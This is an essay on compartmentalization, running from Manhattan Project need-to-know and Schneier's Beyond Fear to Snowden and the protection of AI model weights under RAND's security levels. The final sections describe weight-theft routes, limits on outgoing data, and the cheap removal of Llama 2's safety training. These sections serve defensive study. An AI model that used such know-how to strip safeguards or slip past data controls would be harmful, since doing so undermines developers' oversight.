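# Compartmentalization in Bruce Schneier's Beyond Fear, and its use in AI laboratories

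## Need-to-know before Beyond Fear: military secrecy and early computer security

Compartmentalization means dividing assets, systems or trust so that a breach of one part does not expose the others. The American security writer Bruce Schneier, who began as a cryptographer, recommends it in *Beyond Fear* (2003), a book that teaches general readers how to judge security measures. By then, armies had long divided their secrets this way, and computer scientists had put a version of the idea into their design rules in the 1970s.

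### Clearance, need-to-know and codewords

A security clearance is a government's finding, usually after a background check, that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level. Need-to-know is a further test: even a cleared person learns only what the assigned task requires. In *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein describes passing the first test but not the second. The FBI questioned his friends and neighbors before he received a Q clearance, which he needed for a summer job in 1957 at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. When he arrived, nobody told him or his officemate anything, including what they were supposed to be doing, so the two worked on a physics problem of their own. Later that summer he talked his way onto a trip to watch bomb tests in Nevada. Standing on a tower next to a nuclear device, he heard a vacuum pump running. He had no need to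 know what it was for, and at that point the rule depended on his choosing not to ask.

Governments restrict some secrets to only some of the people who hold the right clearance. They give each of these secrets a codeword and keep a list of the people allowed to see it. Anyone not on the list cannot see the material, whatever their rank, and may not know that the codeword exists. Britain did this in the Second World War with Ultra, its name for intelligence from decrypted enemy messages. Special liaison officers carried Ultra to a few commanders in the field, and most officers of equal rank and loyalty never learned that Britain was reading German ciphers. The circle was small because one careless remark could have led Germany to change its ciphers, and Britain would then have lost the whole source.

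### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, applied need-to-know to 160,000 people. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the civilian agencies that ran the early uranium work had already adopted compartmentalization, but mainly for research groups. The Army took over in 1942, soon put General Leslie Groves in charge, and extended the policy to almost everything. Its regulations allowed people to have information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. Supervisors were to organize employees into small teams, each working on its own phase and barred from inspecting or discussing the other teams' work.

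The Army divided up blueprints, manufacturing and orders as well as people. It split the blueprints of the production plants so that no one could tell from a single set what the whole was for. It told suppliers not to manufacture and assemble an item in the same place. Plant managers spread their orders for raw materials over several firms so that no seller could guess the use from the quantity.

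Most of the workers did not know what they were making. At the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee, which separated uranium, officials gave employees a plausible but false explanation of the process. Gladys Owens, who operated a separation machine there, said years later that she had no idea what she was doing, according to a panelist quoted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. But the historian Steven Shapin, in *Loose Talk*, counts many of the project's elite scientists as the most important group whose knowledge the Army restricted, and they minded more because they were civilians used to talking freely.

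Compartmentalization also protected the project from its overseers in Congress, most of whom were not told about it. Groves held that nobody should have access merely because of a commission or an official position, and he explicitly included members of Congress. The policy held as long as the money came from general War Department funds. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, and with President Roosevelt's approval its leaders briefed three leaders of the House in February and four senators in June. Nearly everyone else in Congress voted on the money without knowing what it was for. *Documents from Restricted Data*, a set of archival papers that accompanies the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, includes a letter of February 1945 from Congressman Albert Engel of Michigan. Engel had heard that the project involved "breaking down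 the atom" and threatened to fight its budget unless someone told him more. The commentary on the letter explains that officials resisted because Congress could have stopped the project by cutting the funds or forcing a public debate, while Germany probably could not have stopped it by learning of it.

Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, departed from the rule. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, set his own information policy in June 1943. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that he opened written material to anyone whom it would help to work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. This was looser than Groves's test, which was whether a person could do the job without the information. Oppenheimer left conversation unregulated, though he urged everyone to think before speaking, and the laboratory began a technical colloquium that soon met every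 week. Groves complained that it ranged too widely over the project, and the two men compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. Badge colors showed who could attend. Bernstein, drawing on Wellerstein's book, reports that people with white badges could come to the colloquium, while those with red badges, such as technicians and secretaries, were allowed to know a good deal about their own jobs but nothing beyond them. Guards with yellow badges could walk through the technical area but were not supposed to hear any secrets.

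This openness applied only inside the fence, and censors read the residents' mail. Groves would have preferred many small compartments, but Los Alamos was in effect one large one, with narrow links to the rest of the project. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, agreed that the two laboratories would exchange only information that helped the work at both, and named the people who could take part. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. Groves also forbade discussion of production schedules at Los Alamos, although the Department of Energy's historians call them vital to the laboratory's work.

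### What the separation cost

Scientists complained about this more than about any other part of the security system. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, criticized it most harshly. He told a committee of Congress after the war that compartmentalization had kept the project's scientists from realizing they could produce enough uranium-235, the fissile form of the metal, to make bombs. Without it, he said, the United States could have had the weapon eighteen months earlier. "We did not put two and two together," he testified, because the twos were in different compartments. He also thought the policy failed to keep secrets, since important matters leaked anyway, and Engel's letter supports him on that point.

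The figure of eighteen months is harder to believe. The historian Stanley Goldberg, in *Big Science* (1995), describes other causes for the slow start. In 1941 senior advisers still doubted that anyone could build a bomb in time for the war, and by that summer none of the six or seven methods for separating uranium-235 had produced a definite result. Freer talk might have settled those doubts sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner.

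Other witnesses made smaller, more persuasive claims. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying the policy meant doing a very hard job "with three hands tied behind your back." Compton suggested in December 1942 that more people should be free to move between compartments. Even Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules for exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too tight. British officials complained that the Americans used the policy as an excuse for keeping things from an ally. James Franck, a German-born physicist who had disliked the system, said in September 1945 that the Army had been unrelenting and had needed to be, but that the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time.

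Groves continued to defend compartmentalization. "Compartmentalization of knowledge, to me, was the very heart of security," he wrote afterwards. He claimed that it also sped up the project by making people "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. His claim about speed fits poorly with the exception he accepted at Los Alamos.

Historians have judged Groves more kindly than the scientists did. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Goldberg argues that Groves understood what the physicists tended to miss, that their work was crucial but only one of many critical components. Goldberg at first shared the common view of Groves as a bumbling officer obsessed with procedure, but came to think him "a genius at putting large organizations together," as Isenstein reports in *Who Was the Man Behind the Manhattan Project?* (1995), a profile for the Library of Congress. In that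 account, Groves divided an enormous task into manageable pieces and reassembled them, and the United States had a bomb in under three years. This supports dividing the work, but it doesn't answer the complaint about dividing the knowledge. A contractor can pour concrete without knowing what the building is for, but a physicist stuck on a problem may need a result from another laboratory and may not know that it exists.

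### A spy inside the compartment

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission and passed detailed information on the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, also gave the Soviets design information. Neither knew about the other, and Hall's material helped the Soviets confirm what Fuchs had given them. Groves's security forces listened to telephone calls and opened letters but caught no spies at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015). Counterintelligence officers first learned of the espionage there in the late summer of 1945, after the war had ended. They had done better at Berkeley and Chicago, where investigators identified several informants during the war and the laboratories dismissed them. By then, however, the Soviet agent in Chicago had sent on a good deal of technical information.

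Need-to-know could not have stopped Fuchs, because he needed the information for his work. He worked on the theory of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by crushing its core with ordinary explosives, and implosion was among the things the Soviets most wanted to understand. Compartments limit how much an insider, a person with legitimate access who could misuse it, can reach, but they don't protect the information in the insider's own compartment. The compartment at Los Alamos was also large, so a spy on its scientific staff could hear far more than a spy at a control panel in Tennessee. The laboratory accepted that risk by holding the colloquium, and it may well have been right to do so.

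The project had to rely on clearance to protect against disloyal scientists, and it bent its clearance rules to save time. In July 1943 Groves ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer "without delay," regardless of what their files contained about his Communist associations. Groves judged Oppenheimer both loyal and essential.

The Soviets also used compartments, and more effectively. Fuchs passed his material to a courier, Harry Gold, so that no weapons scientist had to meet a Soviet official. When the FBI caught Gold, he told them everything he knew. But Hall had used a different courier, so Gold's testimony was no use against him, and the United States never charged Hall.

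### Least privilege

Computer designers met the same problem in the 1960s and 1970s, when computers cost so much that users who had no reason to trust one another had to share them. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight principles for keeping such users apart. One was least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. A program that prints documents has to read the file it is printing, but it doesn't have to delete files or open the payroll. If the program has only the privileges it needs, an attacker who takes it over can read what it prints and do little else.

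Saltzer and Schroeder treat the military's need-to-know rule as one example of a broader principle, least privilege, rather than as its source. The principle applies to programs as well as people, and its primary purpose is to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Their glossary also describes the extreme form, "complete isolation," in which a system separates users into compartments and no information or control can pass between them.

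Another of the eight principles, separation of privilege, requires two keys, held by different people, to open a mechanism. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) illustrates it with the safe that held the launch codes for Titan II nuclear missiles, which had two padlocks so that neither member of the launch team could open it alone. Security specialists call this two-person control. It suits actions such as launching a missile or opening a vault, but it would not have kept Fuchs from remembering a calculation he had done himself.

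The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's standard for computer security, included most of the eight principles. Smith counts least privilege among the five that still thrive, and finds it in almost every textbook. He also describes a fighter jet project of the late 1990s that had accumulated so many separate requirements for keeping data apart that it needed dozens of cryptographic keys, each managed on its own, which he calls a management nightmare.

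### September 11

The attacks of September 11, 2001 made need-to-know a public controversy. *The 9/11 Commission Report*, published in 2004, criticized American agencies for withholding information from one another, and this was one of its main criticisms. The CIA knew early in 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of Al Qaeda, held a US visa, and it learned that March that his associate Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not get the two men onto the government's watchlist until late August 2001. Less than three weeks later, they helped hijack the airliner that struck the Pentagon. The commissioners blamed the need-to-know mindset as well as particular lapses. Need-to-know assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, which nobody could do in this case. Szilard had made much the same complaint about uranium research. The commissioners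 wanted agencies to adopt a culture of "need-to-share" instead.

Schneier had written about the attacks a year earlier, in the first chapter of *Beyond Fear*, "All Security Involves Trade-offs", where he discussed how the attackers compartmentalized their own plot. He estimates that it involved about thirty people over two years. Some had to be willing to die, and others probably did not know they would. He thinks the plan's small size, discipline and compartmentalization were critical in preventing a leak, the most common failure of such an operation. Nobody defected or let the plan slip. Once in the air, each group of four or five hijackers could act without help from the rest.

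Schneier is correspondingly gentle with the intelligence agencies. He writes that they failed to connect the dots mostly because "there really were no dots to connect." In his view, the plan was so new that investigators had no template for interpreting the evidence. Yet he lists several hints himself, including the FBI's arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui in Minnesota a month before the attacks and the fact that American, German and French services had each been watching parts of the operation. The commission's evidence makes his phrase look too strong, because the agencies could have looked for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi by putting their names on a list, without any theory about airliners and skyscrapers. Schneier's point about the plotters still holds, since the plan went ahead even though Moussaoui spent the last weeks before the attacks in custody.

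## What Schneier says: dividing assets and dividing trust

Schneier recommended compartmentalization before he wrote *Beyond Fear*. In *Secrets and Lies* (2000), a book on digital security, the chapter *Security Processes* starts from the premise that some attackers will always get through. It then describes travelers who keep some cash in a wallet and the rest in a pouch under their clothes, so that a pickpocket who takes the wallet "doesn't get everything."

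*The Security Processes*, by a reader of the book, lists the chapter's ten principles, starting with "Compartmentalize". Schneier had published a similar list in an April 2000 magazine column, *The Process of Security*, but it began with "Limit Privilege", the rule that Saltzer and Schroeder had called least privilege. In *Beyond Fear* he uses "compartmentalization" for both ideas, applying it to assets in chapter 8 and to trusted people in chapter 10.

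### Dividing assets

Chapter 8 is about weakest links. A defender has to consider every attack at every point, while an attacker can pick one and concentrate on it. Granneman, who published page-by-page notes on the book, records three ways of coping with this. Defense in depth means several protections in sequence, such as a second wall behind the first. Compartmentalization means a wall around every building rather than one around the city. A choke point is a narrow passage that everything must use, so guards can watch it.

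In a city that used all three, a thief heading for the treasury would have to get through the city wall and then the treasury wall. This defense in depth lowers the chance that the thief reaches anything. A thief who got into the treasury would still face another wall around the armory. This compartmentalization limits how much the thief gains from one successful break-in. The gates are the choke points, and the city needs fewer guards because it can post them there instead of along every wall.

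A choke point is useless if there is a way around it. Schneier's example in 2000 was the desktop modem, which let an office computer connect to the outside world while bypassing the company's firewall. Compartments have a similar weakness when each one relies on the others' checks. Granneman reports the book's example of airports, which treat anyone who has got inside another airport as already checked. A weapon that gets past the guards at one airport can move around the whole system indefinitely. Schneier calls this transitive trust. Although each airport has its own guards, for this purpose the airports form a single compartment that is only as secure as the laxest of them.

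### Brittle and resilient systems

Schneier cares so much about what happens after a break-in because he expects every system to fail eventually. In *Bruce Schneier*, a 2003 interview for the magazine *CSO*, he told Scott Berinato that brittle systems "fail easily, completely and catastrophically," like a house of cards. Resilient systems stay secure when a part fails. He named defense in depth, compartmentalization and flexibility as ways to make systems resilient, and said that chapter 9 of the book covers them.

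Beyond Fear uses the Iroquois Theater in Chicago as an example of relying on a single protection. The theater advertised itself as absolutely fireproof because it had a fire curtain, and the owners didn't install sprinklers. When scenery caught fire in December 1903, the curtain snagged on a stage light, and about 600 people died. By Schneier's definitions this was a failure of safety rather than security, since nobody attacked the theater, but the design was brittle in his sense because it depended on one protection.

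Schneier also considers secrecy brittle. In the interview he discussed a graduate student who had mapped the telecommunications network of the United States, largely from public information. A group of corporate technology chiefs wanted the student to hand over his laptop. Schneier said that securing the network would be resilient, while hiding its weaknesses would be brittle, because nobody can restore a secret once it is out. Dividing secrets into compartments therefore reduces how much escapes in one leak, but a company still can't make a competitor forget a formula that has leaked.

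Compartments can also fail all at once. In chapter 7, Schneier introduces the term "class break" for an attack that defeats every instance of a security feature. Granneman's notes give the example of New York subway turnstiles that accepted 17.5-cent Connecticut Turnpike tokens in place of 90-cent subway tokens. The same company had made both. A passenger who discovered this could cheat at every turnstile in the system.

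Software makes class breaks worse. In *Class Breaks*, Schneier (2016) compares mechanical door locks with the electronic ones in hotels. Someone who picks a mechanical lock has to start again at the next door, even if the design is the same, but someone who finds a flaw in the electronic design may be able to make a card that opens every room, and can publish the method for people with no skill to use. He compares this to the difference between house fires, which strike a few homes a year, and floods, which strike the whole neighborhood or nobody. A hotel with 200 locked rooms therefore has 200 compartments against a lock-picker, but only one against someone with a card that opens them all.

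### Ten vaults

The effect of compartmentalization depends heavily on what is in the compartments, as an invented example, not one of Schneier's, shows. Suppose a treasure is in one vault, and thieves have a 10% chance of breaking in during a year. The owner then splits the treasure equally among ten vaults. Each vault has the same 10% chance of a break-in, independent of the others.

Thieves still take 10% of the treasure on average. The chance that they take all of it falls from 10% to 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, and the chance that they take half or more is only about one in 600. But the chance that they take something rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Exchanging a small risk of ruin for a probable small loss makes sense if losing everything is more than ten times as bad as losing a tenth, as it is for a traveler far from home, but not if any loss at all is a disaster.

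The result reverses if each vault holds a complete copy of the asset, such as a secret recipe. A thief then needs to open only one vault to get the whole secret, so the chance of losing it is 65%, much higher than with a single vault. If the owner instead splits the recipe so that it is worthless without all ten parts, the thief has to open all ten vaults, and the chance returns to one in ten billion.

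A vandal who wants to destroy the recipe rather than read it would have to destroy all ten copies, which is very hard. If the recipe is instead divided into ten indispensable parts, destroying any one of them is enough. By Granneman's account, Schneier notes in chapter 14 that replicating data protects its owner against losing it but leaves more copies to guard against theft.

If we add a class break, there is also a 2% chance each year that someone finds a flaw that opens every vault of this design, including the original single vault.

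| How the owner stores the asset | Chance that a thief gets all of it | The same, with a 2% class break | Chance that a vandal leaves nothing usable (no class break) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vault | 10% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Ten vaults, a tenth in each | 1 in 10 billion | 2% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten vaults, a full copy in each | 65% | 66% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten vaults, all ten parts needed | 1 in 10 billion | 2% | 65% |

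With the treasure split into tenths, the chance of a class break makes total loss 200 million times more likely. The split still helps, because it cuts the risk of total loss from 11.8% to 2%, but almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared flaw. An eleventh vault of the same make would barely reduce it. Using vaults from different makers might reduce it, although Granneman's notes record Schneier's warning that class breaks can happen in diverse systems too.

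Ten vaults also cost more than one, so if the owner spends only what the single vault cost, each of the ten will be weaker. If the chance of a break-in rises to 20% per vault, the average loss doubles to 20% of the treasure, and the chance of losing something reaches 89%. Without a class break, the chance of losing everything is still only about one in ten million.

### Dividing trust

Dividing assets into compartments doesn't stop the people who have authorized access to them. Chapter 10 is about these people, and Schneier thinks every security system needs them, since even an automatic one needs someone to install and repair it. Granneman's notes give the example of Ron Harris, a technician for Nevada's gambling regulator. Between 1992 and 1995 he rigged slot machines to pay out when a player inserted coins in a particular sequence.

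The chapter offers three remedies: choose trustworthy people, give them only the information and access their jobs require, and have them watch one another. The second is compartmentalization applied to a person's access instead of a building. In a later essay, Schneier calls the assets and functions an employee can reach a "sphere of trust" and says organizations should make it as small as possible. What the sphere includes has little to do with seniority. For example, only the armored-car crew, not the bank's president, can open a cash machine to put money in.

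Schneier calls the third remedy defense in depth among people. At a movie theater, one employee sells the ticket and another tears it. The owner can compare the torn tickets with the money in the till, so a dishonest employee needs a partner. The Koh-i-Noor diamond traveled from Bombay to England in 1850 in a double-locked chest inside another double-locked chest, and a different person held each key. *The Meaning of Trust* (2010) expands the list to five techniques, adding that organizations should trust fewer people and should detect and prosecute betrayals afterwards.

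These remedies can conflict. Compartmentalization reduces what each person can reach, but people can check each other only if their access overlaps. Overlap suits actions such as opening the diamond's chest, but each extra person who can read a secret can also leak it. Schneier doesn't dwell on this, and his examples of overlap are nearly all actions, like launching missiles, signing checks and moving money.

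Detection matters because trusted people often have more access than anyone intended. Schneier's example in his 2010 essay is Rajendrasinh Makwana, a contractor at the mortgage company Fannie Mae. On the day the company fired him, he planted a program that would have erased the server it was on and then copied itself to all 4,000 of the company's servers. Another programmer happened to find it a week later. Because the program could have spread to every server, the separate machines were effectively one compartment.

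Divided trust also depends on the people at the top, because two-person control protects much less against a superior who can replace both clerks than against one dishonest clerk. In *DOGE Is Hacking America* (February 2025), Schneier objected to the access that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a new US government office, had gained to the Treasury's payment systems. He wrote that changes to such systems traditionally need several authorized people, just as two bank employees verify a large transfer. He argued that officials had bypassed this rule by order and removed the career staff who enforced it.

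### The book's five questions

*All Security Involves Trade-offs* lists five questions that Schneier wants readers to ask about every security measure: what assets are at stake, what the risks to them are, how well the measure reduces those risks, what new risks it causes, and what it costs.

How well compartmentalization works depends a good deal on the asset. Cash is easy to divide, but a secret that fits into one sentence isn't, because anyone who hears it has all of it. It also depends on the risks. As with the vaults, an arrangement that hinders a thief may help a vandal, and one that keeps out strangers may not stop an insider.

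The hardest thing to judge is how well the measure works. Schneier asks for its performance "in real situations against real attackers," not the manufacturer's account of it. For compartments, that means knowing whether they would fail separately, which is difficult because a shared flaw can go unnoticed until someone uses it. In the example of the ten vaults, one guess about such a flaw raised the estimated chance of ruin from one in ten billion to one in fifty.

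Adding compartments also creates new risks. More compartments need more keys and more keyholders, and the owner has to trust every keyholder. They also create more of what Schneier calls seams, the places where one secure thing meets another. An armored car and a bank are both safe, for example, but the money is exposed while guards carry it between them. Compartments can also separate facts that make sense only together, as they did at the intelligence agencies before September 11.

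The costs are money, time and convenience, and companies have reason to avoid them. In a later *Lawfare* essay, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Market-Driven Brittleness*, Barath Raghavan and Schneier argue that resilience requires a willingness to accept inefficiency, but that economic incentives lead companies to build systems "as brittle as they can possibly get away with."

Schneier's final test is whether the reduction in risk outweighs the new risks and costs combined. He admits that all of these are hard to quantify, and that the five steps only help people evaluate an answer they already have.

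Readers have to assemble much of this themselves. Robert Slade (2004), in *"Beyond Fear", Bruce Schneier*, a review he circulated on security mailing lists, complained that the book scatters related ideas. He saw no need for a separate chapter on resilience (chapter 9), which Schneier could have covered with defense in depth in chapter 8 or class breaks in chapter 7. He also thought that "class break" overlapped with older terms, including least common mechanism, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that users should share as little machinery as possible. Slade still recommended the book, chiefly for the public and teachers, but doubted that professionals would find anything new in it.

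The complaint is fair, particularly for compartmentalization, which appears in chapters 8, 9 and 10. The class break, the idea that most limits it, comes earlier, in chapter 7, so readers have to notice for themselves that one such flaw can let an attacker through all the walls in chapter 8. "Defense in depth" also changes its meaning, from a second wall to a second person. Still, there is some sense in treating a burglar and a bribed guard separately, because they call for different precautions.

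### Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, gave journalists many of the agency's secret documents. He had copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to a later audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General. Schneier applied the three remedies from *Beyond Fear* to the case that year in *How Companies Can Protect Against Leakers*.

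Schneier thought the NSA had failed at compartmentalization. Snowden was a system administrator. Administrators install software, fix faults and move files, so he needed access to everything on many of the agency's systems. He didn't need to read the documents, but on these machines the access his job required also let him read them. The agency had divided its secrets among the people who used the computers, but gave the people who maintained them access to every compartment. An administrator with this access has much the same effect as a class break, except that he doesn't have to discover a flaw.

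Schneier's remedies were mostly to overlap trust and to reduce the number of trusted people. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, had announced two-person control for administrators on highly classified computers and planned to cut the number of administrators by 90%. Schneier approved of both measures, though he said the cuts came too late. He claimed that with two-person control, and a notice to Snowden's superior of every download, the agency would have caught Snowden well before he flew to Hong Kong.

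Schneier wrote that a top-secret clearance cost the government about $4,000 per person, that two-person control could double personnel costs, and that security audits were expensive too. Limiting people to the information they need can also slow down an organization whose needs keep changing. The clearance is by far the cheapest of these measures, because the agency doesn't pay for it every working day. That may help explain why organizations rely on vetting, even though Schneier considers some of its methods, such as lie detectors, worthless.

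The NSA found the other remedies hard to carry out. It drew up 40 security measures after the leak, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34. The inspector general's auditors then examined the seven measures most relevant to administrators and other privileged users, and reported in August 2016 that the agency had effectively carried out only two. One of the two was a new scheme that sorted administrators into tiers and limited their access according to their tasks, which extended compartmentalization to people who had not been subject to it. Two-person control over data centers was only partly in place, and the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The agency had not effectively reduced the number of privileged users or of people authorized to move data on removable media.

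The NSA couldn't say how many privileged users it had started with, because officials had counted them in a spreadsheet they no longer had. In *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* (2017), Schneier wrote that he had assumed the agency had done more.

By then he had become less confident about the remedies. In *The NSA and Snowden*, the programmer Bob Toxen had argued that good security could have stopped the leak. In *How to Stop an Insider from Stealing All Your Secrets*, Schneier (2014) called Toxen's measures mostly obvious and wasn't sure they would have worked against "such a skilled and tenacious leaker." He now said the only thing that would have worked was to "have fewer secrets." This is hard to reconcile with his claim a year earlier that two people and a download alert would have been enough, and he didn't explain the change.

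Taken literally, that is too strong, because an intelligence service has to keep some secrets, as a commenter on his blog pointed out, and an administrator could still have copied those. But storing fewer secrets takes fewer machines and fewer administrators, and an agency with fewer administrators to watch can more easily assign two of them to every sensitive task.

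## Protecting model weights: few copies, few people, narrow exits

An AI company can follow Schneier's advice to have fewer secrets more easily than the NSA could, because much of what it has to protect is in one file, which holds the model weights. These are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those costs and needs only computing time and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, to run the model. RAND put the cost of computing at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

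The thief also escapes the company's monitoring and can undo the model's safety training. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey described how his research group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

A thief needs only one complete copy of a model's weights, so each extra copy adds to the risk, as it did with the recipe in the ten vaults. Cutting the file into pieces doesn't help much, because the company has to bring the pieces together to run the model, and customers use it all day. RAND warns that for some designs even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Companies therefore try to keep few copies and to divide the people, keys, networks and machines around them.

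Weights are still easier to guard than ideas. They fill terabytes, so copying them takes time and produces traffic that defenders can notice. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture and leave with it, and many more people need to know the architecture than need access to the weights. In a later report on algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, RAND writes that weights "can be centralized and secured", while insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

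### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including senior staff at AI companies and government security specialists. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of these against real targets. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

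The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and set a security level to match each class. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, including many hobbyist hackers | Access controls and logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
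| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few central copies, limits on who has access, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

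The top class is far more capable than the others. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares it to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, skills years ahead of public knowledge, and access that a state has built up over decades.

RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

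### Limiting people and outgoing data

At Level 3, RAND starts to treat employees as possible thieves. It suggests that a company let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, through a system that limits output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly, on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each copy. The three limits are the kind of compartmentalization Schneier applies to trusted people, and the approvals are a form of two-person control.

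The limit on output is a choke point. It works because the weights file is huge and most legitimate results are small. RAND gives the example of a researcher who may take out one gigabyte a month. Stealing a one-terabyte model at that rate would take 83 years. But a thief can compress the weights and still have a good model, so RAND advises companies to assume that the file could be made at least ten times smaller. At a tenth of the size, the theft would take about eight years.

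RAND also suggests a cap of 50 such accounts. Together they could send out 600 gigabytes a year, sixty times RAND's suggested ceiling of 1% of the file, so an attacker who controlled all of them could take the compressed model in two months. The company therefore needs a limit on the total as well as individual quotas. At level 4, RAND would enforce such a limit in hardware, for example with low-capacity cables that let out no more than 5% of the file's size each year. An attacker who controlled every account would then need two years to take the compressed model.

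The independent layers provide defense in depth. RAND counts a layer only if its designers expect it to hold even if all the others fail, and it wants testers to attack each layer separately. Two layers that rely on the same password system would therefore count as one.

These measures hinder useful work. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside needs full access to the weights, which breaks RAND's level 3 rules. Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They disagreed just as sharply about limiting output, which is harder for a service that sends text to millions of customers all day than for a research machine that may need to send out very little.

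### A design for level 5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 to make level 5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The people they thank include the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head at Anthropic and a former head at Google DeepMind, though they say this doesn't imply endorsement. The first version, from March 2026, mainly covers what companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips.

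The design's outer compartment is a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it are smaller compartments called "weight enclaves", which hold the most sensitive models and the few systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed, so nobody can try out a new program there. Hardware limits how much data can leave. This limit is meant to hold even if an attacker gets past everything else unnoticed, but it fails if the model is not much larger than the results that people need from it.

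The draft also sorts jobs into five grades by access, with deeper vetting at each higher grade. Only people in the highest grade may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorized people must be present there at all times. At least one person in the highest grade must help approve any operation on the weights. The draft expresses doubt that private background checks are good enough against a foreign intelligence service, and says companies may need the government's help.

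Traffic between sites also has to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. This guards against what Schneier calls a class break, because a flaw in one manufacturer's device doesn't expose the traffic. But the enclaves may share chips and software, and a flaw in either could then compromise all of them.

This separation could seriously hinder training. Companies may want to train one model across several sites, which means exchanging large amounts of data as the weights change. Under the draft, anything above the enclave's limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this may make such training infeasible and lists the problem as an open question.

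Serving customers from an isolated network is hard too. Thiergart and colleagues mostly avoid the problem, because their main case is a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes level 5 buildings for running trained models, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and fixed software.

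### How far companies have come

In his 2024 talk, Jeffrey guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. He had left Anthropic's security team in 2022, so this was an outsider's estimate. He thought level 5 might take five years of research and about a third of an AI company's budget. He also thought a company that paid for it alone would fall behind its competitors.

A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls that Anthropic reports using to protect its weights, including two-person approval for access, limits on outgoing data, separated networks, a block on unapproved programs, and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. The public version of the company's report blacks out caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how completely those six work.

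Anthropic designed these protections to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. They aren't meant to stop states that can combine several unknown software flaws, and Anthropic says that neither it nor any other leading developer can yet do so. Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' defenses, but it has little reason to understate its own. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", its term for people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or can request temporary access. Fuchs and Snowden were insiders of this kind. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's aim is lower in that respect.

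The company expects protecting the weights to get harder. Each data center it rents or builds gives attackers another target. The company has also made it harder to misuse its models through ordinary accounts or to train an imitation on their answers, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took weights or entered the company's core networks. The existing separation between using models and copying them was a real success here, although the contractors were hardly the attackers that levels 4 and 5 are meant for, and they didn't need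 the weights to use the model.

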